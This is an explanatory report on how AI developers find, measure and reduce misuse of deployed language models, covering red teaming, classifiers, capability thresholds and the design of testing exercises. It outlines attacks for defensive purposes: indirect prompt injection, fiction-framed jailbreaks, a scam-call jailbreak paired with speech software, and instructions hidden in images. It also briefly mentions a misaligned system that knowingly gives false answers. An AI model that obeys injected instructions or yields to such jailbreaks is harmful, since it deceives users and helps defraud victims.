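# How developers find, measure and reduce misuse of deployed language models

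## What misuse is and how the cycle against it works

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer written requests by writing things such as explanations, letters and software. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft offer these models to the public. Most people use them for ordinary work and conversation, but some use them to write fraudulent messages, malicious software or harassment. The companies try to find out how and how often people do this, and to make it harder.

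People reach a model in three main ways. The simplest is a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, where the user types into a website or an app. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive the answers. Many people also reach a model through another firm's application, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, without knowing whose model it is.

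In all three cases the model runs only on machines that the provider or its cloud host controls, so every request passes through them. The provider can therefore keep records, search them for patterns, block a request, withhold an answer or close an account. It can also change any of these measures for all users at once. The provider knows least about people who use the model through other firms' applications, because it receives the text and knows which firm sent it but often cannot tell who typed it.

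Most of this control ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately, outside the cycle of monitoring and correction, which works only while somebody hosts the model. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that download sites can take a model down but nobody can recall the copies, that developers cannot make users install a fix, and that further training can remove a model's refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Developers can still build in some protection beforehand. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists later tampering ten times more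 effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

### What counts as misuse

A person misuses a model when they use it to cause harm or break the provider's usage policy, the published rules on what the model may not be used for. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommends that providers prohibit spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support), along with risky uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics.

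Harm and policy violations do not always coincide. Someone who writes erotic fiction on a service that forbids it breaks the rules but may hurt no one. Policies also differ between companies and change over time, so a count of violations partly reflects what a company has chosen to forbid.

Suppose a chat service handles 10 million conversations a day. In some of them, users write messages for romance scams, in which a fraudster poses as an admirer online, wins a person's trust over weeks and then asks for money. The company doesn't know how many of these conversations there are. It can't simply identify them from the text, because a single scam message may look like any other love letter, and the harm lies in what the sender intends to do with it.

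Intent also separates misuse from other kinds of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. A mistake involves no bad intent, as when a system that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. In misalignment, the AI system has bad intent and knowingly acts against what its developer intended, for instance by giving confident answers that it has the information to recognise as false. Shah and colleagues warn that real cases can mix these categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it, and a company would then need remedies for both misalignment and misuse.

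In an attack usually called indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an assistant that reads it on a user's behalf follows them. This can look like misuse in a company's records, but the user is innocent. Closing the user's account would therefore achieve nothing, although a romance scammer whose account is closed at least loses that account. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one defence, "spotlighting", which helps a model tell trusted content from untrusted content.

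### The terms for testing and detection

Red teaming is the probing of a system by people or programs acting as adversaries, to find out how it fails. At the invented chat service, a tester might pose as a scammer and try to get the model to write a month's worth of messages to one victim. As Ray recounts in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), the term dates from the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer-security specialists adopted the word a few decades ago for groups that attack a technology to get its faults fixed.

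Stress testing means testing a system under unusually hard or heavy conditions, such as a thousand rewordings of one request, a conversation that runs for hours, or a request whose purpose is unclear. Writers on the subject do not clearly distinguish it from red teaming. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* describes both as a group of testers intentionally probing a system for its limits and weaknesses. Shah and colleagues describe a misuse stress test as an attack on the assumptions behind a developer's argument that its protections are sufficient.

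A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a user whose request for scam messages is refused might ask instead for love letters by a character in a novel. Plenty of misuse needs no jailbreak because the request looks harmless, as when a scammer asks only for a warm reply to a widow's message.

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. It can be part of the model, such as training to refuse requests for scam scripts, or part of the system around it, such as an hourly cap on requests from each account.

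Many safeguards depend on a classifier, a program that sorts text or behaviour into categories, here "scam" and "not scam". Suppose staff test the classifier on 1,000 conversations they know to be scams and 1,000 they know to be harmless, and it flags 900 of the scams and 10 of the harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful items it flags, is 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags by mistake, is 1%. Staff can usually raise the true-positive rate by letting the classifier flag on weaker evidence, but this also raises the false-positive rate. If nearly all of the 10 million daily conversations are harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% means the classifier wrongly flags almost 100,000 a day.

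### OpenAI's first lessons from a live service

OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers in June 2020 with a model named GPT-3. As a precaution, it started with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. Its rules and detection systems reflected some years of earlier work on influence operations, which are organised campaigns to mislead the public. They first targeted misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

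In March 2022, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. They included people promoting dubious medical products through spam and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common. It also admitted that it had acted more slowly where it had no clear policy.

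OpenAI based one of its first safeguards on a guess about how propagandists work. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the model's output. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Its staff came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or draw attention to it, could be the greater risk. OpenAI gives no figures for the pilot and does not say which violations it counted.

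Microsoft's guidance for customers still recommends limiting the length of inputs and outputs "where appropriate", partly to reduce misuse. This is compatible with the results of OpenAI's pilot, which count against length limits as a general defence in a service with many legitimate uses for long text. A tool that only needs to return a two-line product description works just as well if it cannot produce an essay, and the restriction limits what a person could misuse it for. In a general service, a length limit would do little to stop a romance scammer, who mostly needs short messages.

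Running a live service changed both the harms OpenAI looked for and how it measured them. The company found academic test sets of the time inadequate because they often asked multiple-choice questions, used prompts unlike those that customers wrote, or left out kinds of output that accompanied misuse in practice, such as erotic content. It therefore built its own tests and classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

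### Four stages and how each feeds the next

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud business. Its guidance for customers who build applications on these models divides the work into four stages: identify, measure, mitigate and operate. These customers are often better placed than the model's developer to know who their users are and what they want. The same sequence also fits a provider that runs its own chat product.

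*Identify* begins with what the team knows about the model's abilities and intended use. The use affects how serious a failure would be. In Microsoft's example, inaccuracy is a greater risk in a program that summarises doctors' notes than in one that summarises online articles. The team lists possible harms and ranks them by factors such as likely frequency and severity. Testers then work from the top of the list, checking whether each harm really occurs, and find others that nobody had thought of. The result is a written list of harms in order of priority. At the invented service, the list would now include "writes convincing messages for romance scams", with examples of the requests that succeeded.

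In the *Measure* stage, the team turns each entry on that list into a number. It builds a measurement set of test inputs likely to produce the harm, such as several hundred differently worded requests for scam messages. It then runs them through the system and sorts the outputs using a written definition of what counts as harmful. Microsoft advises teams to do this by hand on a small set first, then automate it once the method works and occasionally check the automatic results by hand. The team ends up with a repeatable test and a first set of results. At Microsoft, according to Ray, the red team passes an issue to a separate measurement team, which judges how serious it is before other groups deal with it.

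A result from a measurement set shows how often the system produces scam messages when testers ask for them, but not how often real users ask, so the company needs a separate estimate from live traffic. A model might comply with 80% of test requests on a service where scammers are rare, or with 5% on one where they are numerous and persistent.

In the *mitigate* stage, the team uses the ranked list and the first results to add safeguards, which Microsoft groups into four layers, from the model itself to what users learn about the product. The team then repeats the measurement. If the model complied with most of the scam requests before the change and few of them after it, the team has some evidence that the change worked, at least on requests like those in the set. If the result hardly changes, as with OpenAI's length limits, the team should try another safeguard. This stage produces a set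 of safeguards and a record of what each one achieved.

*Operate* covers release and everything after it. Microsoft recommends a gradual launch to a limited group, a plan for responding to incidents, and a way to return quickly to the previous version. It also recommends that developers be able to block harmful prompts soon after discovering them, block people who repeatedly misuse the system, and let blocked users appeal. User reports and usage records from the live service contain harms and wordings that the earlier stages missed. Developers add the new harms to the list and the new wordings to the measurement set, then repeat the cycle. Spam for medical products entered OpenAI's cycle this way.

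Microsoft writes that its stages "correspond closely" to the functions in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) names four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Map* corresponds to Microsoft's *identify* and establishes how and where people will use a system and what could go wrong. *Measure* is much the same in both schemes, although NIST's version also includes some monitoring of live systems. *Manage* covers both *mitigate* and *operate*, since it includes treating risks before release as well as monitoring, appeals, incident response and recovery afterwards.

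*Govern* has no stage of its own in Microsoft's list. It covers who is responsible, which rules apply and how much risk the organisation will accept, and NIST intends it to run through the other three functions. For misuse, it includes the usage policy. Lacking a clear policy can slow the response to misuse, as it did at OpenAI. NIST lets organisations perform the functions in any order and does not intend them as a checklist, so "cycle" describes how information flows more than when the work happens. The framework is under revision. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions do not affect the four functions.

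Microsoft has since adopted NIST's names for its own work and added a central review before release and another round of mapping, measuring and managing after it. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The round after release draws partly on outside reports. In 2025, Microsoft's Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Malicious use was among their most frequent subjects.

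## Choosing which harms to test for

A usage policy may ban fraud in a single line, but fraud includes forged invoices, fake shops and romance scams, and each calls for different test requests. The developer therefore has to break the ban down into particular harms. There are always more of these than testers have time for, so the developer also has to decide which to test first.

### From a ban to a testable harm

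Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 products, advises testers to start from the damage someone could do in the real world and work backwards to the ways of doing it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The team sorts damage into security impacts, such as stolen data, and safety impacts, such as hate speech or material that encourages self-harm.

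Developers can narrow the list by considering what the system can do. Some attackers disguise a request in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A small model may not understand base64, so testing it for this attack would probably waste time. A small model probably also knows too little about chemical weapons to be worth testing on them. Where people will use the system matters too, as with the program that summarises doctors' notes.

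Developers can also look outside their own team for harms to test for. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests asking experts in different fields, studying how people misused earlier systems, examining published lists of risks in more detail, and looking at what worries policymakers. The paper concedes that a developer can assess only the harms somebody has thought of.

Each candidate then needs an attacker and a route. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe both with a scheme of five parts, which they apply to a test of automated scam calls:

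| Part | Meaning | In the scam test |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A leading language model |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the steps for repeating it | Reach the model through its API, jailbreak it, and connect it to speech software |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Too little safety training |
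| Impact | The damage that follows | The victim loses money or has their identity stolen |

The testers wrote a prompt that assured the model no user would be harmed and described ways of persuading people. They added text-to-speech and speech-to-text software so that the model could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This showed that a scammer could assemble such a system from readily available parts. The paper gives no figure for how many people the system would fool, so the test justifies putting automated scam calls on the list of harms to test for, but doesn't settle how high they should rank.

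The actor in this scheme can also be innocent, such as a distressed person who receives a harmful reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same content on purpose. Recording the actor separately distinguishes the two cases.

The team must also define which outputs count as failures. If the invented chat service from the previous section told reviewers to flag "manipulative romantic messages", one reviewer might flag half of all love letters and another almost none. A better rule would count a message as a failure if the conversation shows that the user is deceiving a real person about the user's identity, and the message asks for money or prepares the recipient for such a request. This excludes a scene in a novel. The rule also needs to say whether to count a sample scam message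 that a bank employee requests for a warning leaflet. Staff can find such gaps by having two reviewers judge the same hundred outputs separately, and can then rewrite the rule wherever the reviewers disagree.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say this kind of harm is highly subjective and that judging it takes a detailed policy covering many scenarios. For conversations with distressed users, they are writing guidelines that include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms to the user, listed by severity. They found that only specialists could accurately judge outputs about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

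### Ranking by severity and frequency

Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a training page for people who build AI applications, illustrates how to rank harms with a kitchen assistant that might understate cooking times or give a recipe for a lethal poison made from everyday ingredients. The poison recipe could do more damage, but far more users will ask about cooking times. Microsoft acknowledges that the ranking can be subjective, and leaves the final order to discussion, with policy or legal experts where necessary.

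Multiplying frequency by severity seems to give a firmer basis for comparing harms. Suppose the chat service assigns a severity of 1 to any event that costs one person $1,000. Small scams cause 1,000 such events a day, which makes 1,000 points of harm a day. Staff also worry about a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage, a severity of 10 million. They put its probability at 0.0001 a day, or about once in 27 years, so it also scores 1,000 points a day.

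The tie depends on a guess about how likely the attack is. If the attack is ten times less likely than guessed, it scores 100 and the scams matter ten times as much, but if it is ten times more likely, it scores 10,000 and matters more than the scams.

Staff can improve their estimate for scams by sampling conversations and counting complaints, but they can't do this for the attack. If their estimate is right, and the risk is the same every day, there is a 96% chance that a year will pass without an attack. If the attack is ten times less likely than they think, that chance is 99.6%, and if it is ten times more likely, the chance is still 69%. Staff would therefore learn very little from a year without an attack about which estimate is correct.

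### Predicting which misuses will happen

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, propose three stages for gathering evidence of how likely a harm is, which they call plausibility, performance and observed use. A harm is plausible if testers can get the model to do it, or something close to it, even once. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better prompt, an added tool or permission to retry may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

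Performance is how useful the model would be to a malicious user, compared with what they already have. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the students had not checked whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. According to Goldstein and Sastry, later work that did measure uplift over existing tools gave a "messier picture". They also describe how Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often than the human ones. This is better evidence that a model could be used to fake public opinion, because the experiment compared it with human writers on the task itself.

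Observed use means who actually misuses the model, for what and how often. Forecasts of this can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing the source code of encryption software would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. Early misuse of GPT-3, such as spam for medical products, also surprised OpenAI. Evidence from real use is valuable, but people who misuse a model try to hide it, and evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

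### Capability thresholds

For the worst harms, developers mostly ask whether a model could carry out an attack or make one possible, rather than how likely an attack is. They set a capability threshold in advance and commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves this treatment for "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The invented $10 billion cyberattack would not qualify. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

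- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before release. The Critical threshold is for new kinds of danger, and it requires safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many of the "hardened" critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks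 against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

OpenAI first applied this wording in earnest in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical, and that it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It did not have to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack to make these decisions, but it still had to judge what counted as "many" and "hardened".

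Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific about what the model must be able to do. A model reaches Google's Critical Capability Level for cybersecurity when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is probability times severity, so this definition requires the estimate that OpenAI's wording avoids. In April 2026, Google also added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misalignment, but not yet cyberattacks.

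Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons according to whom a model could help. One applies when the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon. A higher one applies when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists able to develop new types of weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

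*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 revision, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical threshold "extremely high". Astra reached the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it. The commentary also warned that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before becoming able to automate attacks. The Critical wording leaves this gap, since a model that made a skilled team ten times faster could fall short of the threshold. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, though mainly to address risks during training and internal use.

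### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

Suppose a user pastes in some server software and asks for a program that proves a flaw in it is exploitable. A company's security staff need such programs to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker could use the same program to break in. Developers call requests like this dual-use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the same problem in the technology as a whole, where the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws also help attackers exploit them.

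Dual-use requests make it harder both to define misuse and to rank harms. Two reviewers can agree on what a piece of code does and still be unable to tell whether asking for it is misuse. Ranking harms by severity times frequency also leaves out the harm done by refusing legitimate requests. If 1,000 people a day ask for code that could be used in an attack, and 990 of them want it to protect their own systems, refusing everyone stops 10 attackers but also obstructs 990 defenders, leaving some of their systems vulnerable for longer.

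Developers therefore let the rule depend partly on who is asking. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that guard against help with weapons. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also opened Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and warned that its safeguards would initially interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted. This approach shifts much of the difficulty from judging text to judging users, about whom a provider often knows little.

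### Harms that the lists leave out

Companies choose these priorities themselves, and critics object that they favour sudden, spectacular harms over diffuse or contested ones. OpenAI's criteria do work this way. Suppose political campaigners use a model to write messages that slightly mislead two million people a day, with a severity of 0.001 each. That is 2,000 points of harm a day, twice as much as either the scams or the cyberattack in the earlier example. Yet no single event is severe, the effect builds up slowly, and people disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Goldstein and Sastry add that employees who believe their company wants to ship a product may play down risks or avoid testing for new ones.

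In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. The previous version of its framework had set a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for the change unconvincing. He argued that OpenAI should prepare its own response to the risk even if society also needs to respond. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the change, and its output recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

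OpenAI replies that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that it deals with the risk elsewhere. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists OpenAI's rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Anthropic similarly says that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns outside its scaling policy. These replies rebut the charge that the companies ignore such harms, but the harms still get less priority than they would with a threshold. For example, OpenAI's commitment to hold back a model until it has sufficient safeguards does not extend to persuasion.

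Google, by contrast, kept a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It calls the level exploratory and recommends against very costly security measures because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. A company can therefore include a contested harm while admitting that it does not yet know how to measure it well. The choice also matters beyond the companies, because frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

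## How a red-teaming exercise is designed and run

A red-teaming exercise can begin once a developer has ranked the harms to test for. Programs can now generate many of the attacks, but developers still rely on human testers to find unfamiliar harms and judge difficult results.

### An early exercise with 324 testers

Anthropic ran a large exercise early on and published its instructions, methods and data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 324 people in the United States through two online marketplaces for freelance work. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but let them choose how to attack and did not define harm.

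In Anthropic's exercise, each tester wrote a line about their plan and then talked with a model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave testers two chances per turn to catch a bad reply. It also produced pairs of replies with one marked as worse, which Anthropic used to train another model to score harmfulness. After each conversation, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

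The testers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with different safeguards. One safeguard placed fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant behaved well, before the user's text. These samples had made the model less toxic in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, but the model did no better against people who could adapt their attacks than one with a single sample conversation. Models trained on human feedback, by contrast, were harder to attack the larger they were.

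The data had large gaps. Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Some testers, whose pay depended on how many conversations they finished, reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. Nobody tried to get malicious code, although the models had been trained on code. Anthropic's staff also knew of successful role-play attacks that the testers never tried. Some testers asked for instructions for making a bomb, but Anthropic did not know whether they could tell a working answer from a useless one.

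Success was also hard to define. Three reviewers rated each attack in a sample of 1,000. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Even after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, kappa was only 0.55, and including the original tester's rating lowered it to 0.49. The testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but other raters would have arrived at a different percentage.

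### Choosing the testers

Suppose the invented chat service is preparing to release a new model and wants to know how useful it would be to a romance scammer. Its red team could include a fraud investigator, who would know how scammers gain trust and when they ask for money, and a security specialist, who would know more ways to get around the model's refusals. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on these models, also recommends including ordinary users who had no part in developing the product, because they may run into harms that an attacker wouldn't think of.

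*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI picks outside testers and decides what they test. Ideally, testing in each area starts with questions about what the risk is, who might cause it and who might be harmed. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas because they know the model best, and the outside experts then broaden or refine the choice. The priorities included natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Independent testers have less reason than employees to play down what they find, although early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

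How much time testers have affects what they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Experts had longer, including six or seven months in two of the exercises, and explored risks in more detail, but the organiser's choice of experts influences which risks they examine. None of the six exercises gave a crowd of ordinary testers both open instructions and plenty of time, which might have covered a wider range of risks.

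Testers also need to speak the languages that users speak. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had used only English in the later stages of training, which teach a model to refuse, yet the refusals and the resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of written text to learn from, so the result may not hold for languages with much less. Even where it does, translating English test requests would not be enough, because people in different places disagree about what is harmful and fall for different scams.

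### Which version they test

The developer must decide how finished the system should be when testers get it. Ahmad and colleagues compare four possibilities:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model might do if nothing held it back | How the product will behave; the raw model may also be awkward to use and seem less able than it is |
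| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses | How safe the complete product will be |
| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether filters and other outer defences work | Possibly the enforcement of policies, and the detection of misuse and response to it |
| After release | How the whole system behaves for real users | The chance to fix faults before users arrive |

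At the chat service, testing the unprotected model would show whether it can write messages good enough to deceive someone, and testing the finished product would show how much effort it takes to get such messages. The service needs both results because a refusal can hide an ability that a new jailbreak later exposes. Microsoft likewise advises testing with and without safeguards and reporting which version testers used.

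How testers access the model also affects what they can do and see. A tester with API access can send hundreds of requests from a program, while one who uses the app sees what a customer would see. OpenAI has also given testers an interface that shows several replies side by side.

In one exercise, Microsoft tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when testers overlaid the malicious instructions on an image as text. A team that tested only typed requests would have judged the model much safer than it was. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks like this often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's internal numbers, which outsiders usually cannot see.

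### Writing the instructions

Testers need to know the purpose of the exercise, how to reach the system, what to look for, how long to spend, how to record results and whom to ask for help. Microsoft recommends starting with open-ended testing and turning the results into a list of harms with definitions and examples. Testers in later rounds work from this list and add to it.

Instructions should also specify whether red-teamers hold long conversations with the model. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of adversarial prompts. Nineteen worked only with single requests. Most were academics, so company teams may work differently. Single requests are a poor way to test for misuse in romance scams, because the fraudster adapts to the victim's replies for weeks.

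Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, investigated how much the wording of instructions affects the results. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the area of harm, whether it defines harm, whether it gives examples, and its length. The other nine concern the organisation of the exercise:

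- the testers' expertise
- the target and the means of reaching it
- permitted and forbidden actions
- the testers' role
- how someone judges success
- the format of reports
- limits on time and other resources
- whether testers work at the same time
- pay or other incentives

Exercises varied widely in length and pay. Some lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks. Testers earned $38 for a short session in one exercise and $2,000 for ten hours of professional work in another.

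The researchers then ran an experiment with five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic (in 2022), Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set at three levels of detail for each of three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm), which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed added instructions for making the poison ricin.

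A language model also played the tester. It wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against each of five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Some targets failed to give a usable response, which left 20,812 results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the responses out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The share of attacks that succeeded varied with the instructions:

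| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without |
| Definitions of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without |
| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long |
| Detail about the harm | 0.183 low, 0.161 medium, 0.173 high |

The effect of detail in the instructions depended on the harm and the target model. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but 5.3% of the time when they named ricin. A specific request for a poison probably triggers a refusal that a vaguer one avoids. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded most often with the most detailed instructions.

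Feffer and colleagues also compared how much success depended on the area of harm testers were instructed to look for and on which of five models they attacked. They measured this using odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeeded at first, the first change would raise this to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The area of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, but neither had a very large effect, since the full statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

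The evidence is stronger for the area of harm and the level of detail than for other features, because the researchers assigned these two and could change them while keeping the original instructions the same. They did not assign examples or definitions, which came from the original instructions. Only the Anthropic and UK instructions contained examples, and only the Meta and UK ones contained definitions. The estimated effect of examples therefore rests on comparing two sets of instructions with three others, which also differed in many other ways. The estimate for length has a similar problem. Short instructions did better than long ones once the analysis adjusted for other differences.

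The testers were simulated too, and a person might respond quite differently to an example or a definition. All the success rates depend on a single judge. The main patterns did reappear when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

Instructions should still include definitions, because reviewers need them in order to agree on what counts as a failure. The experiment is more useful for interpreting results. If the chat service's testers report few cases of blackmail, that may be because their instructions were mainly about romance scams.

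### Recording, sorting and handing over the findings

Suppose a tester at the chat service asks the model to write love letters for a novel, and it does. The tester then says that the recipient is a real widow and asks for a version that requests money. The model refuses twice and complies on the third attempt.

Microsoft advises recording the date, the prompt, a description or screenshot of the output and, if possible, an identifier that lets someone find the exchange again. OpenAI's testers usually also record the category of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. The tester here should keep the whole conversation, because the final request makes little sense without the novel. The tester should also record the two refusals, because otherwise nobody can tell how many attempts the success took.

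A shared spreadsheet is often enough for recording attacks. Testers can read one another's entries, which gives them ideas and saves them from repeating an attack. The records can also be dangerous, because scammers could use any working jailbreaks in them. Ahmad and colleagues therefore recommend strict limits on who can see such findings.

Staff then sort the entries. At OpenAI, they first check whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Some findings are product faults that could also enable misuse. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which an impostor could exploit. OpenAI built safeguards and tests for this.

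A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers cannot tell from one recorded success how often an attack will work. In one of Microsoft's exercises, on gender bias in an image generator, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. The chat service could test the widow conversation the same way, but it would learn only how often that particular attack succeeds. Microsoft tells teams to state in their reports that examples do not measure how common a harm is.

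At Microsoft, the product teams then fix the problems. Developers also use the findings to build repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the system refused each harmful request or rewrote it into an acceptable one.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on difficult requests from real use and from human red teaming, and found that Astra responded more safely. It also tested Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, since a fix can introduce new problems.

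### Bug bounties

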